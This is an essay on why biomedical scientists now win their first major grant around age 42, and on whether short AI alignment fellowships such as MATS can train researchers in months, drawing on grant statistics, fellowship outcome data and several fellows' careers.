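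*The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* reports that the average age at first grant among researchers with PhDs rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. Daniels (2015), in *A generation at risk*, gives averages of 36 for 1980 and 42 for 2011. The latest official figure, from NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), is 42.1 for the 2025 fiscal year. The median for all degrees has been 42 or 43 each year since 2021, while the median is 41 for PhDs and a few years higher for physicians, who may need the extra time for clinical training.

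Most of the rise was therefore over by the mid-2000s. Forecasters had expected new grant holders to be 48 or even 54 by 2016, but they were about 43. The burden of knowledge does not easily explain the long plateau, because biomedical knowledge kept growing, and in Jones's model of inventors training keeps getting longer as technology advances. Researchers may have specialized more narrowly instead of training longer, or policies that favor newcomers may have held the age down.

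The share of young people among all grant holders fell even more sharply. Close to 18 percent of NIH's principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, were 36 or younger in 1980, compared with about 3 percent in 2010. Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, consider increasing specialization a very likely cause of scientists receiving funding later, but they do not test this against other causes.

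The share can also fall because older scientists keep their grants longer. At the National Cancer Institute, NIH's largest institute, the number of people with R01s grew from 2,258 in 1990 to 3,095 in 2016, while the share under 40 fell from about 23 percent (roughly 520 people) to 5.5 percent (roughly 170). If the number of young grant holders had stayed the same, their share would still have fallen to about 17 percent, so the growing number of older scientists explains about a third of the decline.

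### Where the extra years fall

The figures for the cancer institute come from *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce* (Antman, Gorelik and colleagues, 2021), which also reports that the median time from PhD to first R01 doubled from 6 years in 1990 to 12 in 2016. A typical PhD who got a first R01 in 1990 had therefore finished the doctorate around 1984, and one who got it in 2016 around 2004. The table adds the median time to degree for 1984 and 2004, from NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

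| Median | First R01 in 1990 | First R01 in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Years from bachelor's degree to doctorate, biological and biomedical sciences | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Years from starting graduate school to doctorate, biological and biomedical sciences | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Years from PhD to first R01, National Cancer Institute | 6 | 12 |
| Age at first R01, PhDs, National Cancer Institute | 36 | 43 |

The later group did not take longer to complete the doctorate. The first two rows cover everyone who earned a US doctorate in the field, most of whom never receive an R01. However, Antman and colleagues also found that grant recipients' age at PhD rose only slightly.

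Longer doctorates probably contributed to the earlier part of the rise. The median time from bachelor's degree to doctorate rose from 7.0 years for people who finished in 1974 to 8.8 years for those who finished in 1994. These two groups would have received their first R01s around 1980 and in the early 2000s, so longer doctorates could account for up to two of the nearly six years added to the age at first grant over that period. The median has since fallen to 7.9 years, but first grants have not come any earlier. NCSES's *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients* gives a median age of 30.4 for biological and biomedical doctorate recipients in 2024, more than ten years below the median age at which PhDs get their first grant.

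If the foundational knowledge taught in graduate school had grown a great deal, doctorates should have become longer, unless students covered a smaller share of it. Universities may also have limited the length of the degree and left the additional learning to postdoctoral positions (postdocs), in which people with doctorates do research in someone else's laboratory. The stable length of the doctorate therefore shows that the extra time was not added to the degree, but it doesn't show whether people spent that time learning.

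Antman and colleagues separated the time from the PhD to the first R01 application from the time between that application and the first award. About two-thirds of the increase, or four years, came in the first period, and the other two years came in the second. Those two years look mostly like waiting, since these scientists already had a project and a place to carry it out. They may have improved the project after a rejection, but much of what applicants learn from rejection is how to write for reviewers.

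The other four years, which include postdocs, the job search and setting up a laboratory, are harder to interpret. Yewdell (2018), in *What's Fair Is Fair*, recalls that in 1981 a scientist could typically start a group after only a few years as a postdoc, and sometimes after none. Someone who now spends six years as a postdoc may be mastering techniques that did not exist in 1981, or may be ready to start a group after three years but unable to find a job.

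Some scientists also choose their own research questions for years before their first R01, using smaller grants or money from other funders. If scientists came to rely on such money for longer, the age at first R01 could rise even if they began independent work at the same age as before.

### How a queue makes new professors older

A queue forms when more people want permanent jobs than there are openings. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives an example in which 500 people a year earn doctorates and want professorships, but only 100 positions open. Each year adds 400 people to the queue, so 2,000 are waiting after five years if nobody gives up.

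The shortage makes new professors older because candidates who stay in the queue keep publishing. It would not have this effect if universities hired the best 100 graduates each year and the others left for different careers. According to a passage quoted on Nintil, a blog about science, a university has little reason to hire someone after a few years as a postdoc when it could have someone with several more years of training and many more papers. Each candidate therefore has a reason to stay longer, but if they all do, none gains an advantage and all are older when hired. They may well learn something while they wait, but how long they stay depends on their rivals' records rather than on how much they must learn to reach the research frontier.

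Biomedicine produces more new doctorates than faculty openings, as this explanation requires. Biomedical engineering produced about 12 new doctorates for every tenure-track opening between 2006 and 2021, according to *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*. Many of these graduates never wanted a professorship, so the ratio overstates the competition. The age of newly appointed medical school professors rose from between 34 and 36 in 1980 to between 37.5 and 40 in 2004, depending on their degrees. This is about two-thirds of the rise in the age at first grant over the same period, so most of the delay came before universities hired the researchers.

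When professors retire later, younger researchers wait longer for faculty jobs. Federal law allowed US universities to require professors to retire at 70 until 1994, but some states had banned the practice earlier. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, used this difference in timing as a natural experiment. Universities that had to change in 1994 then hired 16 to 23 percent fewer new professors than they otherwise would have. A simulation of the whole system gave a similar result, with 10,700 people hired in 2010 instead of 12,800. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu attribute about half of the rise in professors' average age since 1995 to later retirement, which both kept older professors in their jobs and reduced the hiring of young ones.

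The size of this effect depends on how many jobs universities would otherwise have created. The economists Blau and Weinberg, whom Nintil quotes, attributed only 8 percent of the aging of the scientific workforce to later retirement. They studied all scientists, not just professors, and did not assume, as Ghaffarzadegan and Xu did, that each professor who stays fills a position a newcomer could have had. That assumption is reasonable for permanent university jobs.

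However, they also found that the ages of new hires in science and engineering hardly changed between 1995 and 2010. Later retirement meant that fewer people were hired, but it does not seem to have made new hires much older. It is therefore a better explanation for the scarcity of young professors than for the rising age at first grant. That age had also begun to rise long before 1994.

Scientists who have found a job must still wait for a grant. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* reports that the success rate of NIH applications fell from about 30 percent in 2000 to about 15 percent about 15 years later, partly because the number of investigators kept growing. A scientist who applied once a year would need an average of 3.3 attempts at the higher rate and 6.7 at the lower one. The real difference in waiting time is smaller, because scientists can submit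 several applications a year and many give up.

The wait for a first grant did not shorten when Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and the share of the cancer institute's grants held by young scientists continued to shrink. Scientists who already had laboratories were in the best position to apply for the new money. Between 1990 and 2016, the number of applicants aged 60 to 64 grew sevenfold, while the number aged 35 to 39 stayed the same. Reviewers do not seem to have caused the decline in young scientists' share, since the institute funded similar shares of applicants in every age group in each of the four years that Antman and colleagues checked.

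### What happened when NIH favored newcomers

In 2009, NIH began giving special consideration to early-stage investigators, who have not yet won a major NIH grant and are within ten years of their final degree or clinical training. During review, the agency separates their applications from those of more experienced scientists (Walsh, Moore and Doyle, 2018, *An evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Early Stage Investigator policy*). NIH added a broader initiative for new researchers in 2017.

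These applicants are now funded almost as often as established investigators. In 2023, 29.8 percent of them received funding, compared with 31.9 percent of established investigators and 18.0 percent of newcomers who had passed the ten-year limit, according to NIH (2026). In 2025, when the agency made fewer new awards, the three rates were 18.9, 19.6 and 10.0 percent. The number of first-time recipients fell from 1,877 in 2010 to 1,523 in 2015, then rose to 2,243 in 2020, according to *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*.

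The average age at first grant nevertheless stayed at about 43. Antman and colleagues think the 2009 policy stopped it from rising further, but they also report that the time from PhD to grant had started to level off in 2005. The policy may still have prevented a later rise. It could do little about the years before people apply, when most of the delay occurs. *From improvised to intentional* notes that more generous funding thresholds for early-stage investigators raise their chances but do not bring in more applications.

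The ten-year limit also excludes many of the people who have waited longest. Among PhDs who won their first R01 from the cancer institute between 1996 and 2002, before the policy existed, 65 percent were within ten years of their degree, compared with only 46 percent between 2010 and 2016. Antman and colleagues suggest extending the limit to 12 or 13 years, which would help more newcomers but might raise their average age further.

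The R35 program at NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which does not tie scientists to goals set in advance, seems to have lowered the age at first independent award. *From improvised to intentional* credits it with a reduction of one to two years. If funding rules alone can bring independence forward by that much, some scientists were ready before they would otherwise have received a grant. It is hard to tell how many, because programs for early-career scientists will have younger recipients even if no one gets a grant sooner.

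A queue explains these results better than a growing need for training does, but only if the queue has several stages. Success at the last stage does little for people still waiting for a job. When funders suddenly support more newcomers, some of the extra grants go to people who have waited for years, so the average age may not fall until the backlog clears.

### The case against the burden of knowledge

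Some critics doubt that accumulated knowledge does much to explain the aging of the scientific workforce, or why research spending has grown so much faster than its effect on productivity. They accept that knowledge has grown, that scientists study for a long time and that teams have become larger, but they dispute that researchers must learn more to add to what is known.

Their first argument is that new knowledge often replaces old knowledge. For centuries, astronomers explained the apparent backward motion of the planets with epicycles, small circles added to the planets' paths around the Earth. Improving the system could take a lifetime of study. Copernicus then put the Sun at the center. The simplest version of the new model made worse predictions, but astronomers could improve it by replacing circles with ellipses, without learning the details of the old system. The critics see the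 same pattern in the change from alchemy to chemistry, from Greek geometrical methods to Arabic algebra, and from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's.

This is the familiar point about scientific revolutions, but the last example is a poor one. Einstein gave physicists more to learn, since students still begin with Newtonian mechanics, which is an excellent approximation at everyday speeds and which relativity builds on. Ptolemy's astronomy is an extreme case of a large body of knowledge that later scientists could almost entirely ignore, and there are probably few others like it.

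Replacing a theory can shorten training for the next generation, but the people who replace it usually have to know the old theory well enough to show why the new one is better. Copernicus had mastered Ptolemy's astronomy and kept some epicycles. Even Heisenberg, despite the gaps in his knowledge, had studied the classical theory he helped to replace.

Second, the critics argue that people can use knowledge they have never learned. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without studying the physics of its chips, and a biologist can use an electron microscope or a protein synthesizer without being able to build one. On this view, specialization speeds up discovery because it is mostly a form of trade, in which experts put their knowledge into tools that others can use.

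This is a strong objection to measuring the burden of knowledge by the complexity of a field's equipment, but a weaker explanation of why training should stay short. A biologist who buys a sequencing machine still has to know which experiment to run and when to distrust the result, and each new tool makes more kinds of experiment possible. Tools probably reduce the total amount to be learned in some fields but not in others.

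The third argument attributes these trends to institutions. Networks of applicants and reviewers may keep rewarding the same group of scientists as it ages, and cautious funders may prefer safe, labor-intensive projects. Universities and journals that benefit from exclusivity may add requirements as the number of applicants grows. Careers would then start later and teams would grow even if the frontier of knowledge had not moved. Reformers could reverse these trends by redesigning the institutions, whereas a burden that comes from knowledge would seem much harder to remove.

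Biomedicine best supports the argument that institutional decay causes the delay, because the delay there occurs mainly where people compete for jobs and grants. Jones answered a related claim about reputation by noting that even economists started later, but this does not settle the matter for scientists who depend on large grants. Institutional decay is a less convincing explanation for science as a whole. Inventors also began later, although they do not need a grant committee's approval, and mathematicians in the subfields where Soviet results arrived became more specialized relative to their colleagues. Jones also found that population aging, which some critics raise as a possible explanation for the age trends, accounted for only about 40 percent of the rise among prizewinners.

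Nintil cites a 2013 study by Azoulay and colleagues, which concludes that NIH could do little about the trend if the burden of knowledge were its main cause. Nintil argues instead that the right response is to look for ways to shorten the time learning takes, perhaps with a kind of Wikipedia of science consisting of regularly updated reviews. Some of the burden may be institutional, since schools teach able children at the pace of the average student and researchers waste time finding out what to read.

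### How to tell learning from waiting

The two causes predict different responses to sudden changes in the job market, because the number of openings can change a lot in a year but the amount a biologist needs to know cannot. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* reports that between 2023 and 2024 the share of new biological and biomedical PhDs with definite job commitments fell by 5 percentage points, while postdocs' share of definite commitments rose by 6 to 8 points. A shift that fast suggests that people took postdocs because jobs were scarce.

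The recent fall in grants will provide another test of whether waiting is the main cause of delay. NIH had to pay for more projects in full at the outset, which left less money for new ones, and the number of first-time recipients fell from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025. If waiting is the main cause, the age at first grant should start to rise as rejected applicants try again. The median in 2025 was 42, a year lower than in 2024, but one year is too short for a backlog to affect it. If the age does rise and then falls when the number of awards recovers, learning would be unlikely to explain either change.

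Comparing fields could also help distinguish the two explanations. Biomedical engineering had about 12 doctorates per tenure-track opening, while civil and environmental engineering had fewer than four. If the queue for jobs matters most, researchers should become independent later in the more crowded field, even when both fields have similar amounts to learn. If learning matters most, researchers should become independent later in fields with more to learn, and they should also master a smaller share of what is known in those fields. A queue gives researchers no direct reason to specialize, though committees that reward a long record on one topic might encourage them to.

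One could also check whether researchers' work improves during the added years. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that citations per article fell steadily from the start of the same scientist's career. Averages across scientists can hide this decline because less successful scientists leave, and those who remain are abler on average. The decline suggests that long experience is not necessary for good work, but scientists do much of their early work on projects that a senior colleague directs.

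The best evidence would come from people who skip the wait. NIH's Early Independence Award lets exceptional junior scientists move to independent research sooner (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020, *Final Report of the Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative*). Since 2021, the median age of recipients for whom it was the first major grant has been between 33 and 36, compared with 43 for a first R01. But only about a dozen people a year are in this group, and NIH chose them because they seemed unusually capable, so their success would not show that most scientists could start as early. Comparing them with applicants who only just missed the award would be more informative, since the two groups should be similar in ability and differ mainly in how long they had to wait.

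## Short fellowships in AI alignment research

Biomedical scientists in the United States typically get their first major grant at about 42. In AI alignment, some people publish after a few months of mentored research, and most of them have no doctorate. The main example is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

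MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project, or 10 in some cohorts, and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. They receive a stipend, computing resources and help from a research manager, who keeps the project moving. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and helped produce more than 220 papers.

Most fellows train for longer than 12 weeks. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75 percent of fellows continue into the extension, which makes up about 60 percent of fellows' total time in the program. If the first 12 weeks are the other 40 percent, the average fellowship lasts about 30 weeks. Someone who takes the longest extension stays for nearly 15 months.

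### What fellows know before they start

MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for its summer 2026 cohort, or 5.7 percent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* In summer 2022, its first round with open applications, the program accepted 33 percent of applicants.

MATS does not require experience in machine learning, but many fellows have already had a long education. MATS reported that in its winter 2023–24 cohort, 10 percent of fellows had a PhD, 17 percent had a master's as their highest degree, and 48 percent were still studying for a bachelor's, master's or PhD. Some of those students may have been close to finishing a doctorate, so the share of fellows with serious research training was probably above 10 percent.

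Applicants have also become more educated. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 percent for the summer 2024 cohort to 28 percent for the early 2026 cohort, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44 to 35 percent.

The program selects for skills that take much longer than 12 weeks to learn. In 2026, a language model scored applicants to the empirical track, whose fellows run machine learning experiments. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the weights:

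$$\text{score}=0.50\,R+0.35\,T+0.15\,S$$

R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills. Machine learning engineering makes up half of T, software engineering 30 percent and mathematics 20 percent. MATS multiplies R by 0.85 if the applicant's research experience is in an area adjacent to the projects they applied for, and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one. On a ten-point scale, an excellent researcher from a distant field would have their R reduced from 9 to 5.4, which would lower their total score by 1.8 points. Familiarity with alignment affects the score only through this multiplier, so most of the score reflects what applicants have learned elsewhere.

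A physicist who publishes an alignment paper after a fellowship has trained for years and then specialized for a few months. The fellowship shows how long it can take someone who already has that training to specialize in alignment.

Machine learning also had short apprenticeships in the 2010s. Google's one-year Brain Residency, which began in 2016, accepted people without research experience in machine learning and had them work alongside the company's researchers. Other technology companies started similar residencies. Like MATS, these programs relied on mathematics and programming that residents had already learned.

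As a field grows, such programs can choose from more people who already know it, so the effective entry requirement rises even if the official one stays the same. This has probably happened at MATS, where someone who would have got in easily in 2022 now competes with about 17 other people for each place. The competition could make new fellows older and more experienced even if the research requires no more knowledge than before, as the wait for jobs does in biomedicine.

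Tougher selection has not visibly improved fellows' work. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) found that mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Mentors' expectations may also have risen, which would hide an improvement. Some people close to the program think fellows have got worse, because fewer can explain why AI might be an existential risk. Its organizers reply that fellows' technical ability, which most mentors now want, has risen. Both sides could be right, since they are describing different skills.

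### What fellows publish and where they work

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks whether former fellows have published at least one paper. The table separates those who left after the main program from those who took the extension.

| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54 percent) | 19 of 25 (76 percent) |
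| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62 percent) | 31 of 33 (94 percent) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70 percent) | 37 of 46 (80 percent) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48 percent) | 47 of 75 (63 percent) |

In the first three cohorts, which have had the most time to publish, the overall rates are 62 percent without the extension and 84 percent with it. The extra months probably help, but MATS grants extensions partly on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work so far, so people who were already doing well are more likely to stay. Some of the 22-point difference must be a selection effect.

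Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the early 2026 cohort had published about half a year later. A 12-week fellowship can be long enough to do the core of a project, but rarely to finish a paper as well.

Fellows' earlier careers also help to predict who publishes. MATS built a statistical model to predict this from fellows' applications. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the model ranked the one who published higher 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the model on the same small groups used to build it. In the two most recent cohorts, the applicant's existing publication record was the best predictor. Some fellows who publish after MATS would evidently have published without it.

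Applications are worse at predicting how mentors rate fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application features explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in three successive cohorts. This doesn't mean prior training is unimportant, because only applicants who passed selection were rated, so the least prepared are missing from the comparison. The same problem affects MATS's finding that a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did.

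MATS reports that about 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded startups in the field. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and smaller research groups such as Redwood Research and METR. MATS also reported the results of an earlier survey of alumni of the first four programs. Of the 72 who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. The response rate was only 46 percent, and alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply.

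A fellowship does not always lead quickly to a good job. MATS followed up with participants in its spring 2024 extension about five months after the extension ended. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and had succeeded.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. They mentioned increased research or technical skill most often (32 times), but also a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Résumés and references help people get hired even if they have learned nothing, so employment rates are a poor measure of what the training does.

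The field is also small enough for MATS to shape it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, including 500 in governance and other non-technical work. More than 500 people had been through MATS by January 2026. If 75 percent of them stayed in the field, nearly 400 alumni would work in it, about a third of the total. The estimate of 1,100 may be too low, but so many of the people hiring know MATS well that a high placement rate is unsurprising.

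### The comparison that is missing

Measuring what the fellowship adds would require comparing fellows with equally able people who did not attend. The 63 applicants on the waiting list for summer 2026 are an obvious first comparison group. Mentors had ranked them as people they would be willing to work with, so they should resemble the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers.

One cohort would be too small. If about 60 percent of people in each group would publish anyway, and each group had 63 members, a difference of less than about 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so pooling two years of admissions would reduce that threshold to about 7 points, assuming waiting lists of similar size. A lottery among applicants whom mentors considered equally good would be better still, because even small differences in rank may reflect differences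 in ability.

However, some waitlisted applicants will join other fellowships, and MATS encourages people to reapply. Asked what they might have done without MATS, 24 percent of fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent said alignment research with a mentor. Fellows could give several answers, so these groups may overlap, but up to 37 percent might have worked on alignment that winter anyway.

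This comparison would show whether MATS is better than the alternatives, but a fellowship could be much better than working alone and still be too short. To test whether it is long enough, one would have to wait several years and then compare fellows who arrived with research training to those who arrived without it, on work whose questions they chose themselves. The fairest comparison would include both people who left after 12 weeks and those MATS chose for an extension.

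### Who chooses the question

MATS describes its fellows' projects as independent, but fellows usually choose their research questions with their mentors. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, fellows and mentors develop research directions together, and fellows become more independent as the program goes on. Many fellows would qualify as independent under the National Academies' definition, which requires only the freedom to choose either the problem or the approach. Fewer would qualify if an independent contribution requires choosing both.

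Two other programs divide the work differently. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the AI company Anthropic has run since early 2025, mentors propose ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentors. The MATS Residency, launched in August 2026, asks applicants to submit their own plan.

| | MATS fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | MATS Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for most | 4 months | 6–24 months |
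| Participants | 631 since late 2021 | more than 200 since early 2025 | up to 30 a year, starting in 2027 |
| Source of the question | fellow and mentor together | mentor's proposal, which the fellow helps to shape | resident's own plan |
| Experience expected | machine learning experience helpful but not required | no doctorate, papers or machine learning experience required | a substantial body of work, but no doctorate required |

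Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals. The goal was for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The program now lasts four months. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of all fellows have published work from it and that over 35 percent of those in past cohorts have joined the company full-time. An earlier announcement said that more than 80 percent had produced papers. The 65 and 80 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because a paper can be produced without being published and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

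The fellowship also gives Anthropic a long job trial. After four months, a mentor knows how well a fellow carries out a project, which is what the company needs to know before hiring a research contributor. The company learns less about whether the fellow could have come up with the project.

Mentors' roles can vary considerably from paper to paper. Johannes Treutlein joined MATS in summer 2022 and worked with Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a paper about the risks of AI systems that make predictions. Hubinger was the lead author, and Treutlein has said that MATS made it easier to get involved in Hubinger's projects. On this paper, Treutlein contributed to his mentor's research program rather than doing independent research.

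About a year after the fellowship began, Treutlein published a follow-up at a 2023 conference. It covered forecasts that can change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one, and how to reward honest forecasts in such cases. Doctoral students also often take a first step toward independence by working on a narrower question that grows out of a mentor's larger one. Treutlein later started a doctorate in computer science and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, so the fellowship was the start of a longer training.

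A second case began with a more experienced fellow. Neural networks learn by adjusting their internal connections after each example, and normally any example can change any part of the network. *Gradient Routing* presents a way to block some of these adjustments, so that particular examples change only a chosen part. In a simple test, the team trained a network on handwritten digits so that different parts of its internal representation specialized in different digits. A developer might use this method to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, then remove that part.

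The team released the paper in October 2024, after the summer cohort. Its members reported to the funding platform Manifund that they revised the paper while one conference was reviewing it and then resubmitted it to another. Outside funding paid for some of the main results. Two members also began writing a research agenda based on the method and advising others' projects.

Research leads plan an agenda and guide other people's work, which is better evidence of independence than the first paper was. But Alex Cloud, who co-wrote the paper, already had a PhD in statistics and had done applied research at Riot Games and Amazon, according to MATS's *Alex Cloud*. Cloud now works at Anthropic and mentors MATS fellows. The fellowship redirected someone who already knew how to do research, so it would be misleading to say that MATS trained Cloud as a researcher in 12 weeks.

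Jesse Hoogland came closer to posing an original question. Hoogland joined Hubinger's group on deceptive AI but became interested in how AI systems develop during training. That interest led to a new line of research, developmental interpretability, and an organization to pursue it. MATS features such people on its website because they succeeded, so their cases show what is possible after a short fellowship, not what is typical.

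MATS's plans suggest it sees a limit to what short fellowships can do. *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, the application page for the MATS Residency, asks for work on foundational questions that take "years, not weeks, to pay off." One of the Residency's tracks offers a two-year research position as an alternative to a doctorate or postdoc, and requires applicants to show they can make progress on an open-ended problem. People whose only research experience is a 12-week project on a question their mentor supplied would find that hard to show. The first residents start in 2027, so there are no results yet.

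### Whether alignment is a shallow field

If short fellowships work, this may be because people have little to learn before reaching the frontier of alignment research. Physics in the quantum era had several features you would expect in such a field, including young discoverers and a reliance on recent papers. Alignment seems to share some of these features, but each could have another explanation.

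*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Its model of the period since 2010 gives growth of 21 percent a year. The model assumes that each organization has always been its current size, which overstates the field's past size and therefore understates its growth. The counts are educated guesses based on staff pages and publications.

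Even if the field grew by only 21 percent a year, it would double in about three and a half years. At least half of its researchers would have joined in that time, so newcomers would write many of its important papers even if they had no special advantage.

MATS counted 7,800 citations to its fellows' papers in January 2026 and more than 19,000 later that year. Changes in how MATS counts citations may explain part of the increase, but the literature that could cite these papers must have grown quickly. Papers in a fast-growing field will mostly cite recent work, as they do in computer science, regardless of what researchers had to learn before writing them.

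*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctoral program in AI safety, points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. This is strong evidence that a doctorate is not necessary, but it is not much evidence about how long training takes, because people can spend as many years learning to do research at a company as at a university. Two examples also can't show how common such careers are. That would require comparing the share of research leads who have no doctorate with the share among all alignment researchers.

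Much of what alignment researchers need to know comes from other fields. Suppose a project requires three years of mathematics and programming and four months of reading about alignment. A mathematics graduate who can program would need only the four months of reading, but a historian would need the three years of training as well. Fellowships select people like the mathematics graduate, so the time their fellows need reflects how long it takes to learn alignment's own literature and leaves out most of the time needed to learn the material from other fields.

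The skills applicants need differ between subfields. MATS compared the applicants ranked by different groups of mentors and found that mentors in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill. Mentors working on ways to control and supervise AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Mentors' preferences among applicants may differ from what the research requires.

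Many newcomers may lack judgment about what to work on. Thomas Larsen, a MATS fellow in 2022 and 2023, recalls that the alternative to MATS was studying a difficult mathematical theory alone, without a view of which parts of alignment mattered. Larsen estimates that MATS at least tripled the speed of learning. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that a field with few established results can still be hard to enter without guidance. A mentor can supply judgment during a project, but fellows need to have acquired some of their own by the end.

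Jones predicts that training is equally long in shallow and deep fields. Even if alignment is shallow, its short fellowships do not clearly contradict this, because many fellows arrive after years of study in another field, and some go on to a doctorate or a long extension of the fellowship.

### Experiments and theory

Short projects suit some parts of alignment better than others. A good example from interpretability is a 2023 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and four coauthors, which MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* features among its fellows' research. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. They may do so because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over many of them.

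Cunningham and coauthors trained a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. They then checked whether these features were easier to interpret than the neurons. They also used the features to locate the parts of the model's activity that caused its behavior on a simple grammatical task, and did so more precisely than earlier methods.

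A newcomer can learn quickly from work like this, because they can soon find out from an experiment on a small model whether an idea has failed. How many failures someone has seen may matter more than how many months they have trained. In 12 weeks, a fellow could test 20 or more ideas if each took a few days, but only one if each took two months.

Theorists get much less feedback of this kind. MATS's theory track covers the mathematical and philosophical principles behind agency and safe reasoning. A researcher can check whether a proof is correct, but can't run an experiment to settle whether the proof's definition of an agent will apply to future AI systems. Newcomers have to rely on the judgment of experienced people, who disagree with each other.

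Theory has far fewer potential mentors than interpretability. In the 2025 count of organizations, groups classified under interpretability had 122 full-time researchers, while active groups classified under agent foundations or theoretical research had 12. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability and leaves out theorists in mixed groups, but the difference is still large. Many people would like to do theory. For summer 2026, 687 applicants selected the theory track, compared with 1,683 for the empirical track. Applicants could select several tracks, so probably fewer than 687 wanted mainly to do theory.

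The design of the fellowship may discourage people from working on questions that take a long time to answer. Fellows present a poster at the end of the main program, and MATS considers their work up to that point when it awards extensions. Some experienced researchers complain that most projects are shallow because fellows need something to show after three months. One mentor has responded by looking for fellows who would be happy to spend the whole time thinking. Longer funding could encourage slower work more reliably, because people would not have to risk their next position on an idea that might take a year to work out.

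If short training is possible because of feedback, fellows without earlier research experience should reach independence sooner in interpretability than in theory. MATS could test this with the records it already keeps, by following both groups for several years and noting who proposed each paper's question. Publication counts alone would favor interpretability even if its fellows never chose their own questions, because experiments lead to papers faster.

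## The doctorate as training for leading alignment research

A fellow who spends three months on a mentor's question can learn to carry out a project. Learning to choose the question probably takes longer, and most scientists learn it during or after a doctorate. Gleave (2024) argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate is the best default for people who want to lead alignment research, but not for most people who want to work in the field. Gleave completed a doctorate in AI at Berkeley in 2022 and runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research.

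The argument depends on the difference between research leads and research contributors. A research lead comes up with ideas, picks the best ones and decides how to respond to the results. A research contributor mainly carries out projects that others conceived, for instance as an engineer at an AI company. Gleave advises future contributors to join a strong engineering team instead of a doctoral program, because they will learn more quickly there how to build and run experiments. People who want to work in communications, operations or project management have little use for a doctorate either.

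Research leads also need engineering or mathematical skill, because they have to try many ideas before they can tell good ones from bad. Gleave estimates that it typically takes about five years to become a research lead. This is an experienced researcher's judgment, not a measurement, and it may partly reflect how long universities keep their students, since a doctorate also takes roughly five years.

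### How a doctorate could teach people to choose questions

Gleave's main argument is about feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell within a week whether it is promising. Over five years, someone who learned only from finished projects would see about 10 results, while a student who proposed an idea every week would get about 250 judgments from a mentor, along with the reasons for them.

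However, a mentor can only predict what testing an idea would show. In a young field, where even experienced researchers have seen few ideas succeed or fail, many of these predictions will be wrong, and a student who learns to imitate them will learn the mistakes too. Gleave therefore suggests studying how several good researchers think, including postdocs and older students. Gleave thinks students whose judgment begins to differ from their supervisor's are on their way to becoming research leads.

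Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, also thinks this judgment develops slowly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda compared a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which needs many good examples to learn from. Programmers can find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but researchers may need days or weeks to learn whether they designed an experiment well, and months to learn whether the project was worth doing. Newcomers who follow Nanda's advice to learn the quicker skills first and rely on a mentor's judgment in the meantime can publish long before they are ready to lead research.

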